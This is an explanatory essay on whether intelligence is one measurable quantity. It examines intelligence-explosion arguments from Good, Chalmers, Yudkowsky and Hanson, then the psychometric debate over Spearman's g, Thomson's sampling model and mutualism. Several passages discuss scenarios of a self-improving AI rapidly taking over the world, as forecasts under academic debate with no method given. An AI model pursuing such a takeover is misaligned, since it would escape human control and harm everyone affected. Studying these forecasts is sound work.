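# Is intelligence a single quantity, and what follows for forecasts of a singularity?

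## What does a forecast of an intelligence explosion assume about intelligence?

A technological singularity is an abrupt break in human history that some forecasters expect advanced machines to cause. They usually expect it to come from an intelligence explosion, in which machines become able to improve machine intelligence and each improvement speeds up or enlarges the next. For decades people discussed the idea mostly in science fiction, popular books and internet forums, and academic philosophers paid it little attention before about 2010.

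Forecasts of an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a quantity that can grow. Critics reply that the word covers a loose collection of abilities, such as calculating, remembering, planning and persuading, and that such a collection has no amount that could grow. Much of the dispute is about evidence from human test scores and measurements of AI models. Some of it concerns the argument itself, because a forecaster can use the word "intelligence" while relying on very little of what it suggests.

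### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Within a couple of sentences he concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

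1. Someone builds an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is one of the intellectual activities in which it surpasses everybody.
3. It can therefore design better machines than any person can.
4. It is itself a machine that people designed, so it can design a machine better than itself.
5. The new machine can do the same in its turn, and so can each of its successors.

Good did not explain why the machine could improve on its own design. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) later argued in *The Singularity* that if humans could design the machine, and the machine can produce a better design than any human could, then it can improve on its own design.

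Everything down to line 3 follows from Good's definition, which requires the machine to beat humans at every intellectual activity, including design. This part of the argument doesn't depend on what those activities have in common or how to add them up. It would also work for a machine that designed machines better than any engineer but was worse than a child at everything else. Line 4, however, depends on what "better" means. A machine that excels at design might build one that excels only at forecasting the weather, and the chain would end there. For the chain to continue, each machine must be better than its maker at designing machines, so "better" must refer to the same property at every step.

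Good's wording did not specify that property. He had been vaguer still in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), where he wrote of a machine that is "good enough" and goes to work on "an even better machine". The economist Robin Hanson later asked whether "intelligence" in arguments like this one means anything more than being better in all the ways people care about.

### Chalmers's version and the proportionality thesis

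Chalmers restated the argument as numbered premises, so that an opponent has to say which one is false. He defines AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ as a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, or superintelligence, as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will come soon after AI, and that AI++ will come soon after AI+. He allows centuries for "before long" and decades for "soon after". He also qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps capable systems from using their capacity to build others, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention.

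The step from AI+ to AI++ is a more careful version of Good's chain. A system called AI₀ creates the first AI+ system, AI₁, which exceeds it in intelligence by an amount δ. If every system in the series can create a successor that exceeds it by at least δ, then by mathematical induction the series eventually reaches superintelligence. The induction depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument and perhaps the most promising one for an opponent to attack.

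How far intelligence rises depends on whether the gains shrink from one generation to the next. If δ is a ratio and each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations multiply the starting level by more than a hundred, the multiple Chalmers suggests, for illustration, as a mark of superintelligence. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, intelligence never reaches 22 percent above its starting level, however many generations pass.

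All of this assumes that "10 percent more intelligent" means something. Chalmers acknowledges that the argument depends on intelligence existing and being comparable between systems, and as a simplifying assumption he adopts a measure that gives every system a value. For his purposes, intelligence is a matter of behaviour and dispositions to behave, so a machine with superintelligent outputs counts as superintelligent whether or not it is conscious. He concedes that if the argument succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure, and he builds a second argument that does not use the word "intelligence".

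### Other things people call a singularity

Chalmers uses "singularity" for the intelligence explosion itself. Other writers use the word differently, and an objection to one use may not apply to another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, sorted the uses into three schools in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007).

Eliezer Yudkowsky placed I. J. Good and himself in the intelligence explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, which can in turn improve intelligence, creating a feedback cycle. In the strong form of the claim, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar magnitude, and the process runs away like a nuclear chain reaction. If the average were 0.9, a single improvement would lead to an average of ten in total, including itself, before the process died out. Describing improvements as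 similar in magnitude assumes that their sizes can be compared.

A second school defines the singularity as a horizon beyond which people cannot predict the future. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described a point at which "our models must be discarded", because minds greater than human ones would be driving events. He expected it between 2005 and 2030. He took his mechanism from Good, whom he quotes at length, including Good's estimate that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not be built within the twentieth century. The horizon requires much weaker assumptions about intelligence than the mechanism does, because it can exist within a single game and without general intelligence. Yudkowsky's example is IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, whose moves a person could predict only by playing at its level.

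Vinge also saw that speed and intelligence might be different. He called a mind that is only faster than a human one "weakly superhuman". Strong superhumanity would take more than speed, though he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would reach any human insight.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea of the singularity as accelerating change. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he defines it as a future period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. In his models, the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring on the order of 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Growth stays finite, and the curve looks vertical only to people who have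 not enhanced themselves. An argument from such trends can be made from the price of computing without mentioning intelligence, but Kurzweil also expects that by the end of the century the machine part of human intelligence will be "trillions of trillions" of times more powerful than the unaided human mind. A critic who thinks that intelligence has no amount can reject that prediction without disputing the trend in computing prices.

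The strong versions of these views conflict. Yudkowsky points out that anyone who extends today's trend in chips to 2099 is predicting events past the point where Vinge says prediction fails. They are also assuming that progress won't speed up once smarter-than-human minds are designing the chips.

Chalmers also describes a speed explosion, an idea he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computer speed doubles with every two years of work, and that the workers are human-level AI systems running on those same computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. If physics allowed it, the whole infinite series would fit into four years. Nobody disputes that speed is a quantity, so critics of treating intelligence as a single quantity have little to object to in the arithmetic. They can still ask how the human-level systems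 came about, and Vinge's example of a dog's mind run at high speed is a reason to doubt that speed alone would take those systems much further.

### What "intelligence" would have to be like

The explosion that Good and Chalmers describe might require "intelligence" to meet up to four conditions, some much more demanding than others.

The least demanding assumption is that intelligence can be ordered. Calling a machine AI+ places it above the most intelligent human, which requires only an ordinal scale. The numbers on such a scale show which of two things has more, but not how much more. The psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, gives the hardness of minerals as a classic case. If one stone scratches another, it is harder. Diamond is 10 on the usual scale and corundum is 9, but the scratch test does not measure how much harder diamond is. Replacing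 the numbers 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 50 and 51 would lose no information, because the order would be the same.

Comparing amounts requires more than an order. A ratio scale has equal units and a zero that means none of the thing, so "twice as much" has a definite meaning. Time is measured on such a scale: a two-hour film lasts twice as long as a one-hour film, whether we measure in minutes or hours. Stevens places interval scales, such as Celsius, between ordinal and ratio scales, because they have equal steps but an arbitrary zero. Chalmers's definitions require progressively stronger scales, though he doesn't remark on this. AI+ requires an order. AI++ requires comparing the gap between machine and human with the gap between human and mouse, so it requires something like an interval scale. Describing a generation as 10 percent more intelligent than the last requires a ratio scale, as do Kurzweil's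 trillions.

Stevens wrote that the intelligence scales of his day were ordinal scales that tried to approximate interval scales, and that psychologists had no need to define zero intelligence. On a scale like that, "10 percent more intelligent" has no meaning. This is a difficulty for the literal form of the proportionality thesis, but it does not prove that intelligence lacks amounts, because the limitation may lie in the test, as it does with hardness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* point out that the scratch test is only one way of measuring hardness, and that the methods of Brinell, Vickers and Knoop allow engineers to put it on a ratio scale.

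Good's forecast also requires one cause to raise many abilities. He predicted that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, which follows only if gains in machine design come with gains in medicine, physics, politics and other fields. Chalmers observes that people care about an explosion because they care about particular capacities, such as the capacities to do science, create weapons, bring about peace and be happy. He considers it a substantive open question whether any of these would rise with the ability that drives the explosion, though he finds the connection more plausible for science than for happiness. If none of them did, machines might become extremely good at designing machines of their own kind while most of life went on as before.

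Finally, the forecast assumes that as systems become more intelligent, they also become better at designing intelligent systems. A chess program that improves at chess does not thereby improve at writing chess programs, so its progress still depends on programmers. Chalmers allows that intelligence in general could be like this, so that more intelligent systems are no better at design. Some recent forecasters describe the feedback loop directly. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*, for instance, distinguishes feedback through AI software, chip technology and chip production. In that account, progress in making AI has to lead to further progress in making AI, and how such progress relates to "intelligence" is a separate question.

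### Three doubts that need different answers

Critics of the singularity tend to conflate three complaints. One is that the word "intelligence" is vague. If nobody can say what intelligence is, a forecast that it will explode tells us very little. Hanson's question about "better" is part of this complaint. A definition would fix the vagueness, but the lack of one counts against the forecast less than it may seem to. People could tell hot things from cold ones, a real difference, long before they had thermometers or a theory of heat.

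A different objection is that intelligence consists of many abilities, which might rise and fall separately even if everyone agreed on what they were. The computer scientist Nick Szabo suggests this when he describes machines as having narrow skills. A definition of intelligence can't settle whether the abilities go together in fact. If they don't, there may be no single way to rank systems by intelligence: when one system is better at proofs and another at negotiation, which is more intelligent depends on how much weight each ability gets. One system ranks higher whatever the weights only if it is at least as good at everything and better at something, a relation known as dominance. Good's ultraintelligent machine dominates every human being by definition, but the definition doesn't guarantee that each of its successors will dominate the one before it.

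One can also accept that intelligence is a real, single quantity and still deny that it can grow explosively. Height is a real quantity on a ratio scale, yet children eventually stop growing. Chalmers lists ways the growth of intelligence could be limited: human beings may already be near an upper limit, they may be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves, or each gain may be smaller than the one before. The philosopher David Thorstad takes this position in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), arguing that the hypothesis rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth. A critic who says that gains in intelligence will shrink accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that those gains have sizes. The same critic can also argue that intelligence has no amount, but that is a separate objection, because if it is true, there is no rate of growth to argue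 about.

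## Does "intelligence" mean more than being mentally better?

In June 2011 Robin Hanson published a short parody, *The Betterness Explosion*, on his blog. He asks readers to imagine someone discovering the basics of a theory of betterness, which explains how to make anything better in the ways people care about. The discoverer uses it to become healthier, richer and better organised, and also to improve the theory. After several rounds of this he can start a better business, win elections or build a better weapon, and before long he owns or rules the world. So it would seem very important that the first person to find the theory be nice.

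Hanson admits that this sounds silly. "Better" mostly describes people and what they want, so there is little reason to expect a powerful theory of it. But he writes that intelligent, well-meaning people tell nearly the same story about intelligence. In their version, someone finds a powerful theory of intelligence and builds a machine that is good at making itself more intelligent. Within days or weeks, the machine can do almost anything, including take over the world.

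### The argument step by step

Without the jokes, the argument has seven steps:

1. People have little reason to expect a powerful general theory of how to make things better.
2. "Intelligent" means much the same as "mentally better". An intelligent person, machine or company has a great many useful mental capacities, and there is no one capacity called intelligence.
3. To make something broadly more intelligent, one therefore has to improve a wide range of capacities.
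4. Theories that improve capacities usually improve a narrow range of them. Very general and useful theories are rare.
5. The exception is the removal of an artificial handicap. Someone too drugged to think regains many abilities at once when the drug wears off.
6. For one machine to improve itself broadly and suddenly, somebody would need a theory of the rare, general kind.
7. We should therefore want clearer signs that such a theory exists before taking the fear of a sudden takeover especially seriously.

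Hanson does not call the takeover impossible. He also does not dispute two weaker forecasts, that the future world and many of its creatures will be mentally more capable than people are now, and that the world's mental capacity will grow at an increasing rate, much as growth has sped up over history. In a later summary, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he wrote that the world economy will probably go through a transition within the next few centuries, after which it may double every few months or faster, instead of every fifteen years as it does now. Someone could accept all seven steps and still expect such a transition.

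Asking for signs first makes sense only if the signs arrive in time to act on them. In 2019, Hanson told AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, that he expected to see concrete signs of problems before it was too late. People who expect a takeover within weeks of the first sign will find this unhelpful, so step 7 partly depends on the answer to the question in dispute.

### What carries over from betterness to intelligence

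Most people will grant step 1, but Hanson's reason for it doesn't apply to intelligence. He says "better" reflects human wants. A better cup of tea is one that people prefer, and there may be nothing else that all better cups have in common. But he describes intelligence as being broadly capable in ways that matter for a thing's own tasks and goals. A burglar can be intelligent, and a chess program can beat its opponent, whether or not anybody wants that. Whether a system reaches its goals depends on the system and its surroundings, and a theory could in principle explain it.

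The comparison holds only for breadth. Being better covers an enormous range of unrelated things, and Hanson thinks being mentally better does too. He considers the restriction to mental abilities minor, because most of the betterness we care about is mental. But that restriction removes a lot of the variety. A person's mental abilities all depend on one brain, and memory and speed are useful for many tasks, whereas tea, cars and haircuts have no working parts in common.

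Even if "intelligence" names a collection, we can't infer from step 3 how many separate improvements are necessary. Physical fitness is also a collection, which includes running, swimming and climbing stairs. Nobody has to train for each separately, because a stronger heart helps with all of them.

### How rare are general theories?

Step 4 is an empirical claim, and the argument depends on it more than on any other step. Hanson defended it at length in a 2023 interview that the political commentator Richard Hanania published as *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*. He borrowed the AI researcher Douglas Lenat's picture of knowledge as a hierarchy from the abstract to the specific. Someone running a coal plant relies on the physics of energy, which applies everywhere, but also needs to know about coal, where the pipes enter the building and the people who work there. Most useful knowledge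 is specific. General discoveries matter more individually, but Hanson thinks the typical innovation is not very abstract, even when innovations are weighted by their impact.

His evidence includes the history of locomotives. Their speed and energy efficiency rose fairly steadily, with an occasional jump, as one would expect if most innovations were small and a few were large.

General discoveries can be rare and still account for much of the total improvement. Suppose a field makes 1,000 discoveries, of which 999 each improve a different skill by 10 percent, while one improves all 1,000 skills by 10 percent. That one discovery accounts for about half of the total improvement. Step 4 therefore has to be a claim about how much general discoveries improve skills, as well as how often people make them.

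Hanania gave the germ theory of disease as an example of a powerful general discovery and said he would rather have it than a surgeon's detailed knowledge of technique. Hanson replied that abstractions usually need many concrete facts before they are useful. Nobody can build a steam engine from thermodynamics without also knowing which materials melt at which temperatures, and engineers built steam engines before thermodynamics was developed. This is good evidence that general theories seldom work alone, but it is weaker evidence about how much an undiscovered theory of thinking could do. The record of general methods in AI, where one way of training now serves many tasks, is more relevant to that question.

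Hanson concedes more with the drug example in step 5 than he acknowledges. If one chemical can impair most of a person's mental abilities, those abilities must depend on something in common. Hanson could answer that when the drug wears off, the person only regains abilities that evolution and years of learning had already built. But a natural limit might work in the same way. A system that had learned to do many things but could keep only a few facts in mind at once might do most of those things better if it could keep more facts in mind. A limit resembles the drug only if the system already has abilities that the limit is holding back.

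### Two replies from the comments

One reader of the post thought the comparison failed at step 2. The reader argued that a general theory of betterness is meaningless, because no single mechanism could explain what makes cups of tea, cars, planets and girlfriends all better. But many kinds of intelligent behaviour, in the reader's view, could well come from the same mechanisms, and improving those mechanisms would improve the behaviour in general. Hanson answered that theories of betterness can exist but are unlikely to add great power, and that much the same is true of a comprehensive theory of intelligence.

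The reader is right that the parody's absurdity doesn't transfer to intelligence. But Hanson had asked for signs that anyone can find common mechanisms and improve them quickly, and the reader shows only that such mechanisms are conceivable.

Another reader disputed step 6, the assumption that a sudden improvement would need a theory. If a computer ran the same pattern as a human brain, and computing power was cheap, someone could add a batch of neurons and see whether the system ran mazes better. They could also copy the part that handles hearing and connect it to other kinds of data, or plug in memory for particular tasks, and keep whatever worked. Evolution also produced the brain without a theory, but every change had to fit into DNA and living tissue, and changes that might take a programmer an afternoon took tens of thousands of years.

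This reply does not affect step 3, because a developer could manage without a theory and would still have to improve many capacities, perhaps one at a time. Trial and error also needs a test for each change, and a system selected for running mazes may improve only at mazes. Some tests are quick and easy. Even a weak chess player can see which of two programs wins, for example. Finding out whether a machine has become better at running a company takes much longer.

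Researchers can test which view is right by changing the design of a system while keeping its data and computing power fixed. If Hanson is right, most changes should improve a few related abilities and leave the rest about the same, and broad progress should come from adding up many such changes or from using more data and computing power. If the first reader is right, some single changes should greatly improve largely unrelated abilities, such as proving theorems and negotiating a price. The improvement should also extend to tasks that nobody used during development, since developers who test on a hundred tasks may have fitted the system to each of them.

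### A measure without a knob

Hanson is less hostile to treating intelligence as a quantity than the parody suggests. In the interview with Hanania, he distinguishes abstractions that correspond to a "knob" in the world, which people can turn to change things, from those that only summarise what people hope for. There is no knob that makes the world nicer, for example. He is willing to count intelligence, meaning the ability to do many mental tasks, as a real parameter of a system, comparable to the wealth of a firm. By that standard Walmart is intelligent, and the United States is more so. But a firm cannot become rich just by deciding to, and he sees no reason to think a machine could become more intelligent that way.

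Hanson had used such a measure himself in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). He said that by an AI's growth he meant growth in its total capacity to do things, something like economic product, because that seemed the simplest overall metric. Economic product is on a ratio scale. Hanson therefore accepts, at least for some purposes, that one number can describe what a system can do, but he objects that the number has too many causes for anyone to raise it quickly. One problem with this kind of measure is that prices change. Employers once paid people for their skill at arithmetic, but a machine that excelled at it would now add almost nothing to its owner's income.

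Hanania objected that a human is surely more intelligent than an ant, and that a machine might think a million times faster than a person. Hanson replied that Walmart does not grow 100,000 times faster for having 100,000 employees, and that twice as many researchers would not necessarily mean twice as much economic growth. This is a reason to expect less than proportional gains, but they could still be huge. If each doubling of research speed raised the rate of progress by only 50%, a millionfold increase in speed would multiply that rate by more than 3,000. Hanson's other point is stronger. He said that innovation also requires trying things out in the world, and faster thinking does not make the world respond faster.

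### Could one machine overtake everyone else?

Hanson most wants to resist the local forecast, in which one small project overtakes the whole world. He opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are useful for improving one another. The company plans to keep its improvements secret until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He then asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

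Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few key ones. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's project differed from a self-improving machine in how fast and how strongly its output fed back into its own capacity to improve. Engelbart's tools did not change his engineers' brains, so the case is weak evidence about a machine that can redesign itself.

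They also disagreed about how much growth was being claimed, and how fast. Hanson put it at more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week, or some sixty doublings at roughly one every three hours. Yudkowsky rejected that figure. He imagined some years of work to reach a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude before the AI could build machinery atom by atom, and more growth after that. He added that an explosion lasting two years would support his argument as well as one lasting a week.

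The underlying disagreement was about what a mind consists of. Yudkowsky held that intelligence is the ability to learn many things, not knowledge of many things, and that it depends mostly on architecture, the general design of a mind. On this view, a single deep insight into architecture could improve learning in every subject. Hanson agreed that the brain's design could be improved, since evolution produces clumsy designs. But he replied that this didn't show how much architecture matters compared with content, the specific knowledge a mind holds, or how easily anyone could find a series of powerful improvements.

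Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again, live, in June 2011. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Hanson wrote that the key issue was how "chunky" and powerful the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. Yudkowsky had cited human dominance over chimpanzees as a sign that such insights exist. Hanson attributed that dominance to culture, which brings only minor benefits until a species has enough of it. If he is right, a small difference in brains was enough to carry humans over a threshold. No great architectural insight is then needed to explain human dominance, but a modest change can sometimes have enormous effects. Hanson expected a different outcome next time because latecomers to farming and industry still made large gains, while chimpanzees could not copy humans well enough to benefit.

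Some of his other evidence is dated. He cited IBM's quiz-playing program Watson as a success built from many small contributions, and the view of older AI researchers that new architectures mostly rearrange old ones. Both predate large language models, in which one system can write code, translate and solve mathematical problems. He also observed that most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods more intensively. That fits his view that no one team would pull far ahead, because cheaper hardware is available to every team, but it fits less well with the idea that broad improvement is hard to achieve.

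Another difficulty, which a reader raised under the same post, is that the first AI researcher better than any human might produce ten or a hundred times as many insights per week. Its lead could then be large even if each insight were small. Hanson concluded that superintelligences will exist and that their abilities will come mainly from vast knowledge and computing resources.

Hanson repeated the case in his book *The Age of Em*, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. He defines "smarter" as better able to do a wide range of mental tasks with fixed resources. Holding resources fixed separates being intelligent from being rich or numerous, which his comparison with Walmart does not do. He lists fifteen reasons to doubt a local intelligence explosion, including that many distinct parts of the brain contribute to each task. Muehlhauser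 considers Hanson one of the best-informed critics of the idea, but agreed with a reader who complained that the works Hanson cites give much weaker support than his wording implies.

### Does the word explain anything?

Hanson has also tried removing intelligence from the argument. The researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had warned of machines superior to humans in manufacturing, scientific discovery, charisma and strategy. *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"* reprints a reply in which he quoted their warning with "descendants" in place of the words for machines, and it still made sense. He argued that it matters that our successors could have more capacity than we do and different values, whether the capacity comes from intelligence or from raw physical power. This explains why such successors might be dangerous, but not how soon they will come, because that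 depends on where the capacity comes from.

*The Futility of Intelligence*, a post by the pseudonymous writer XiXiDu, turns a similar substitution into a general test. Its example is the claim that an AI will conquer the world because its superhuman intelligence lets it invent nanotechnology. Without the part about intelligence, the claim is that the AI will conquer the world by inventing nanotechnology, which explains just as much about how it would happen. Replacing "intelligence" with "magic" has the same result. XiXiDu concludes that people use "intelligence" as an explanation even when it doesn't help them predict anything new.

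One commenter answered by comparing "intelligent" with "fast". Saying that a cheetah won a race because it is fast rules out a head start or rivals who weren't trying. Saying that General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent likewise rules out luck, larger numbers and better weapons. Neither statement describes muscles or neurons, but an explanation can be informative without reaching the lowest level.

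However, speed is easy to measure without holding a race, while a general's intelligence is harder to measure without looking at the battles they won. Another commenter pointed out that if four battles are evenly matched, one general in sixteen will win them all by luck. If brilliant generals always win and half of all generals are brilliant, a general who wins all four is about 94 percent likely to be brilliant. If only one in a hundred is brilliant, the probability is about 14 percent. Even a brilliant general might have a talent for tactics that would be of no use in chess.

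The defender of the word "intelligence" replied that a dog would make a terrible general, chess player, mathematician, politician and chef, however much training it had. Humans did not evolve a separate ability for submarine warfare, so something more general must explain why they are better at it than dogs. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the word is meaningless, because a large gap between two minds can predict the result of contests that neither has entered. The comparison is weaker evidence about how the gap arose, since human and dog brains differ in many ways. It also doesn't show that when two minds are closer than a human's and a dog's, the same one will do better at every task.

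The philosopher Shannon Vallor makes a stronger claim than Hanson's. In an October 2025 post, which the blog 4gravitons quotes in *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, she compares general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning materials released. She argues that general intelligence, like phlogiston, is an outdated concept that refers to nothing real, and that a richer scientific account better explains anything it could be used to explain. She thinks researchers should study particular capabilities instead of looking for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Hanson, by contrast, can accept intelligence as a useful summary, as economists accept national wealth.

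The blog agrees with much of this. Computing systems differ in memory, processing speed, algorithms and the data they learn from, and no rule of thumb works for every problem. But the blog argues that AGI makes sense as a product. "Word processor" is not a scientific category either, and no program does everything people do with words, yet everyone knows what the term means, and the technology transformed secretarial work. AGI would similarly be a machine that does enough intellectual tasks well enough for people to use it instead of hiring someone.

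This supports AGI as a commercial goal but not the intelligence explosion, because a product can replace many workers and still be bad at designing its successor. The blog also relies on the factual claim that a decent number of intellectual tasks come bundled together. If they do, a system's results on some tasks will predict its results on others, and Vallor's comparison to phlogiston will be too harsh. Chemists abandoned phlogiston because they had an account of burning that explained more. Similarly, to replace a single score, a list of separate capabilities would have to predict results better.

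## Does the general factor in human test scores show that intelligence is one thing?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists have studied for more than a century. A single variable, the general factor or *g*, summarises much of what scores on different tests have in common. If *g* is an ingredient of thought, an engineer might be able to give a machine more of it, but there may be no such ingredient to add if *g* only summarises the variation in many separate abilities.

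### Spearman's table

The psychologist Charles Spearman reported the pattern in 1904. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared children's places in four school subjects with their talent for music and their ability to tell two nearly identical tones apart. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means that one tells you nothing about the other. At a preparatory school, all fifteen correlations were positive:

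| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. Spearman's group had only 33 children, and the pitch figures came from just the 22 who had music lessons, but later researchers have found the same pattern in much larger groups and with very different tests. However, *g versus c*, a comparison of individual and collective intelligence, notes that published tables of test items often contain low, zero and even negative correlations.

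Spearman also noticed that the columns are roughly proportional. The correlations for classics are about 1.2 times those for mathematics when the other subject is French, English or music, and about 1.5 times when it is pitch. A single factor common to all the subjects would produce roughly this pattern. Suppose each subject depends partly on that factor and partly on something specific to the subject. The correlation between two subjects is then the product of their loadings, where a loading is a subject's correlation with the common factor. If classics had a higher loading than mathematics, its correlations with the other subjects would all be higher by the same ratio.

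Spearman concluded that correlations between dissimilar mental activities come entirely from one "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He added that this claim needed far more evidence, and its strict form did not hold. In larger and more varied sets of tests, verbal tests correlate with one another more than the general factor, g, can explain, and so do spatial tests. Psychologists therefore added narrower factors for these groups and placed g above them in a hierarchy.

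### How factor analysis gets one variable out of many

Factor analysis is a family of methods for replacing many correlated scores with a few variables. The simplest version finds the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation.

If four tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, and each is rescaled to a variance of 1, their total variance is 4. The tests are interchangeable, so the best weights are equal, and because the method requires the squared weights to add up to 1, each weight is one half. The plain sum of the four scores has a variance of 10, which is 4 from the individual tests plus 0.5 for each of the twelve ordered pairs. Halving every score divides that variance by four, leaving 2.5. The first component therefore accounts for 2.5 of the 4 units of variance, or 62.5 percent, compared with 25 percent if the tests were uncorrelated.

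A model with a common factor gives a slightly lower figure, because it separates what the tests share from what is specific to each. Every loading is then about 0.71, the square root of 0.5, and the factor accounts for half the variance. Real test batteries give roughly similar results. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* puts g's usual share at 40 to 60 percent, while the statistician Cosma Shalizi, a critic of g, puts it closer to a third.

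Shalizi argued in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) that finding a general factor adds almost nothing to the finding that test scores are positively correlated. If all the correlations are positive, the algebra guarantees a leading factor on which every test has a positive loading. That factor doesn't have to be large, but it often is. He generated a thousand random tables of positive correlations among five imaginary tests, and on average a single factor described 47 percent of the variance.

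The surprising discovery is therefore the positive manifold itself, since mental tests could mathematically have been uncorrelated. But the way psychologists choose tests may exaggerate it. In Shalizi's first random table, one test fitted the general factor badly. When he dropped it, as someone building an intelligence test might, the factor's share rose from 56 to 68 percent. Psychologists who accept a new test only if it correlates with the old ones will always find a strong g.

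### Thomson's independent elements

The educational psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in the 1910s that Spearman's pattern does not require a common cause. *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability* (Thomson, 1951) gives the mature version of his sampling theory, in which a mind has many small elements, called "bonds", some inherited and some learned. Each test uses some of these bonds, and two tests correlate because they happen to use some of the same ones.

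Suppose there are 1,000 elements that vary independently from person to person, and each test uses a random 500. Two tests will share about 250. If all the elements matter equally, the correlation between two tests is the number they share divided by the number each uses, which is 250/500, or 0.5. Four such tests would give almost exactly the table in the worked example, with a first component that explains about 62.5 percent of the variance. Yet only about 62 of the 1,000 elements would contribute to all four tests. With ten tests, an average of about one element would contribute to all of them.

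More generally, if one test uses a fraction *p* of the elements and another uses a fraction *q*, the expected correlation is √(*pq*). Tests that use more elements have higher correlations with every other test, which produces Spearman's proportional columns. Thomson checked how close to proportional the columns are by working out every possible case for minds with very few elements. With 6 elements, the departures from proportionality were often large, although they averaged zero. With 12 elements, there were 1,078,110 cases, and the variance of the departures was less than half as large. A real mind would have so many elements that the departures would almost disappear.

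Shalizi repeated the exercise on a computer with 2,766 independent abilities, eleven tests and 1,000 simulated people. One factor described 48 percent of the variance in the scores, and a standard statistical test gave no evidence that a second was needed. He admits that this result is too good, because scores from real intelligence tests fail the same statistical test. Thomson's model in its simple form therefore produces scores that fit a single factor better than real scores do.

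Defenders of g have a good reply in *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025), which argues that Thomson assumed the general ability he claimed to do without. If any element can contribute to any test, then each element is a small piece of general ability, and the fraction of elements a test uses is its g-loading under another name. Tredoux also objects that Thomson never explained how a mind would divide a problem among its elements and combine the partial answers.

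The first complaint is right about the mathematics, but the two accounts differ on what would happen if somebody tried to improve a mind. If g is a single cause, one improvement to it raises every test score. On Thomson's account, improving one of a thousand elements has almost no effect, and a general improvement requires changing hundreds of them. When Hanson asks whether intelligence has a "knob", he is asking which account is correct.

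### Abilities that help one another grow

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006, called mutualism. They borrowed the mathematics from ecology, where species can help one another grow. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow more explanations and so learns to reason better, which in turn helps the child work out the meanings of more words. The abilities may start out unrelated and become correlated as children develop.

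van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, set out the equations. Each ability *x* grows along an S-shaped curve towards its own limit *K*, which depends on genes and environment, and the other abilities add to its growth. When growth stops, the level of each ability equals its own limit plus a contribution from the others. With four abilities and equal effects, the first one ends up at

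*x*₁ = *K*₁ + *c*(*x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄)

where *c* is the strength of the help. If the four limits vary independently and by the same amount, and *c* is about 0.16, the abilities correlate at 0.5. That is the same table again, and again no single cause produces it. van der Maas and colleagues proved the general version of this equivalence: with equal effects between abilities, mutualism implies exactly the same table as a one-factor model with equal loadings.

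This model predicts that improving one ability also improves the others, but by much less. In the example, raising the limit of one ability by 10 points raises that ability by about 11 points and each of the others by about 3. This roughly fits the evidence on training, which van der Maas and colleagues describe as showing weak transfer, mostly to related abilities.

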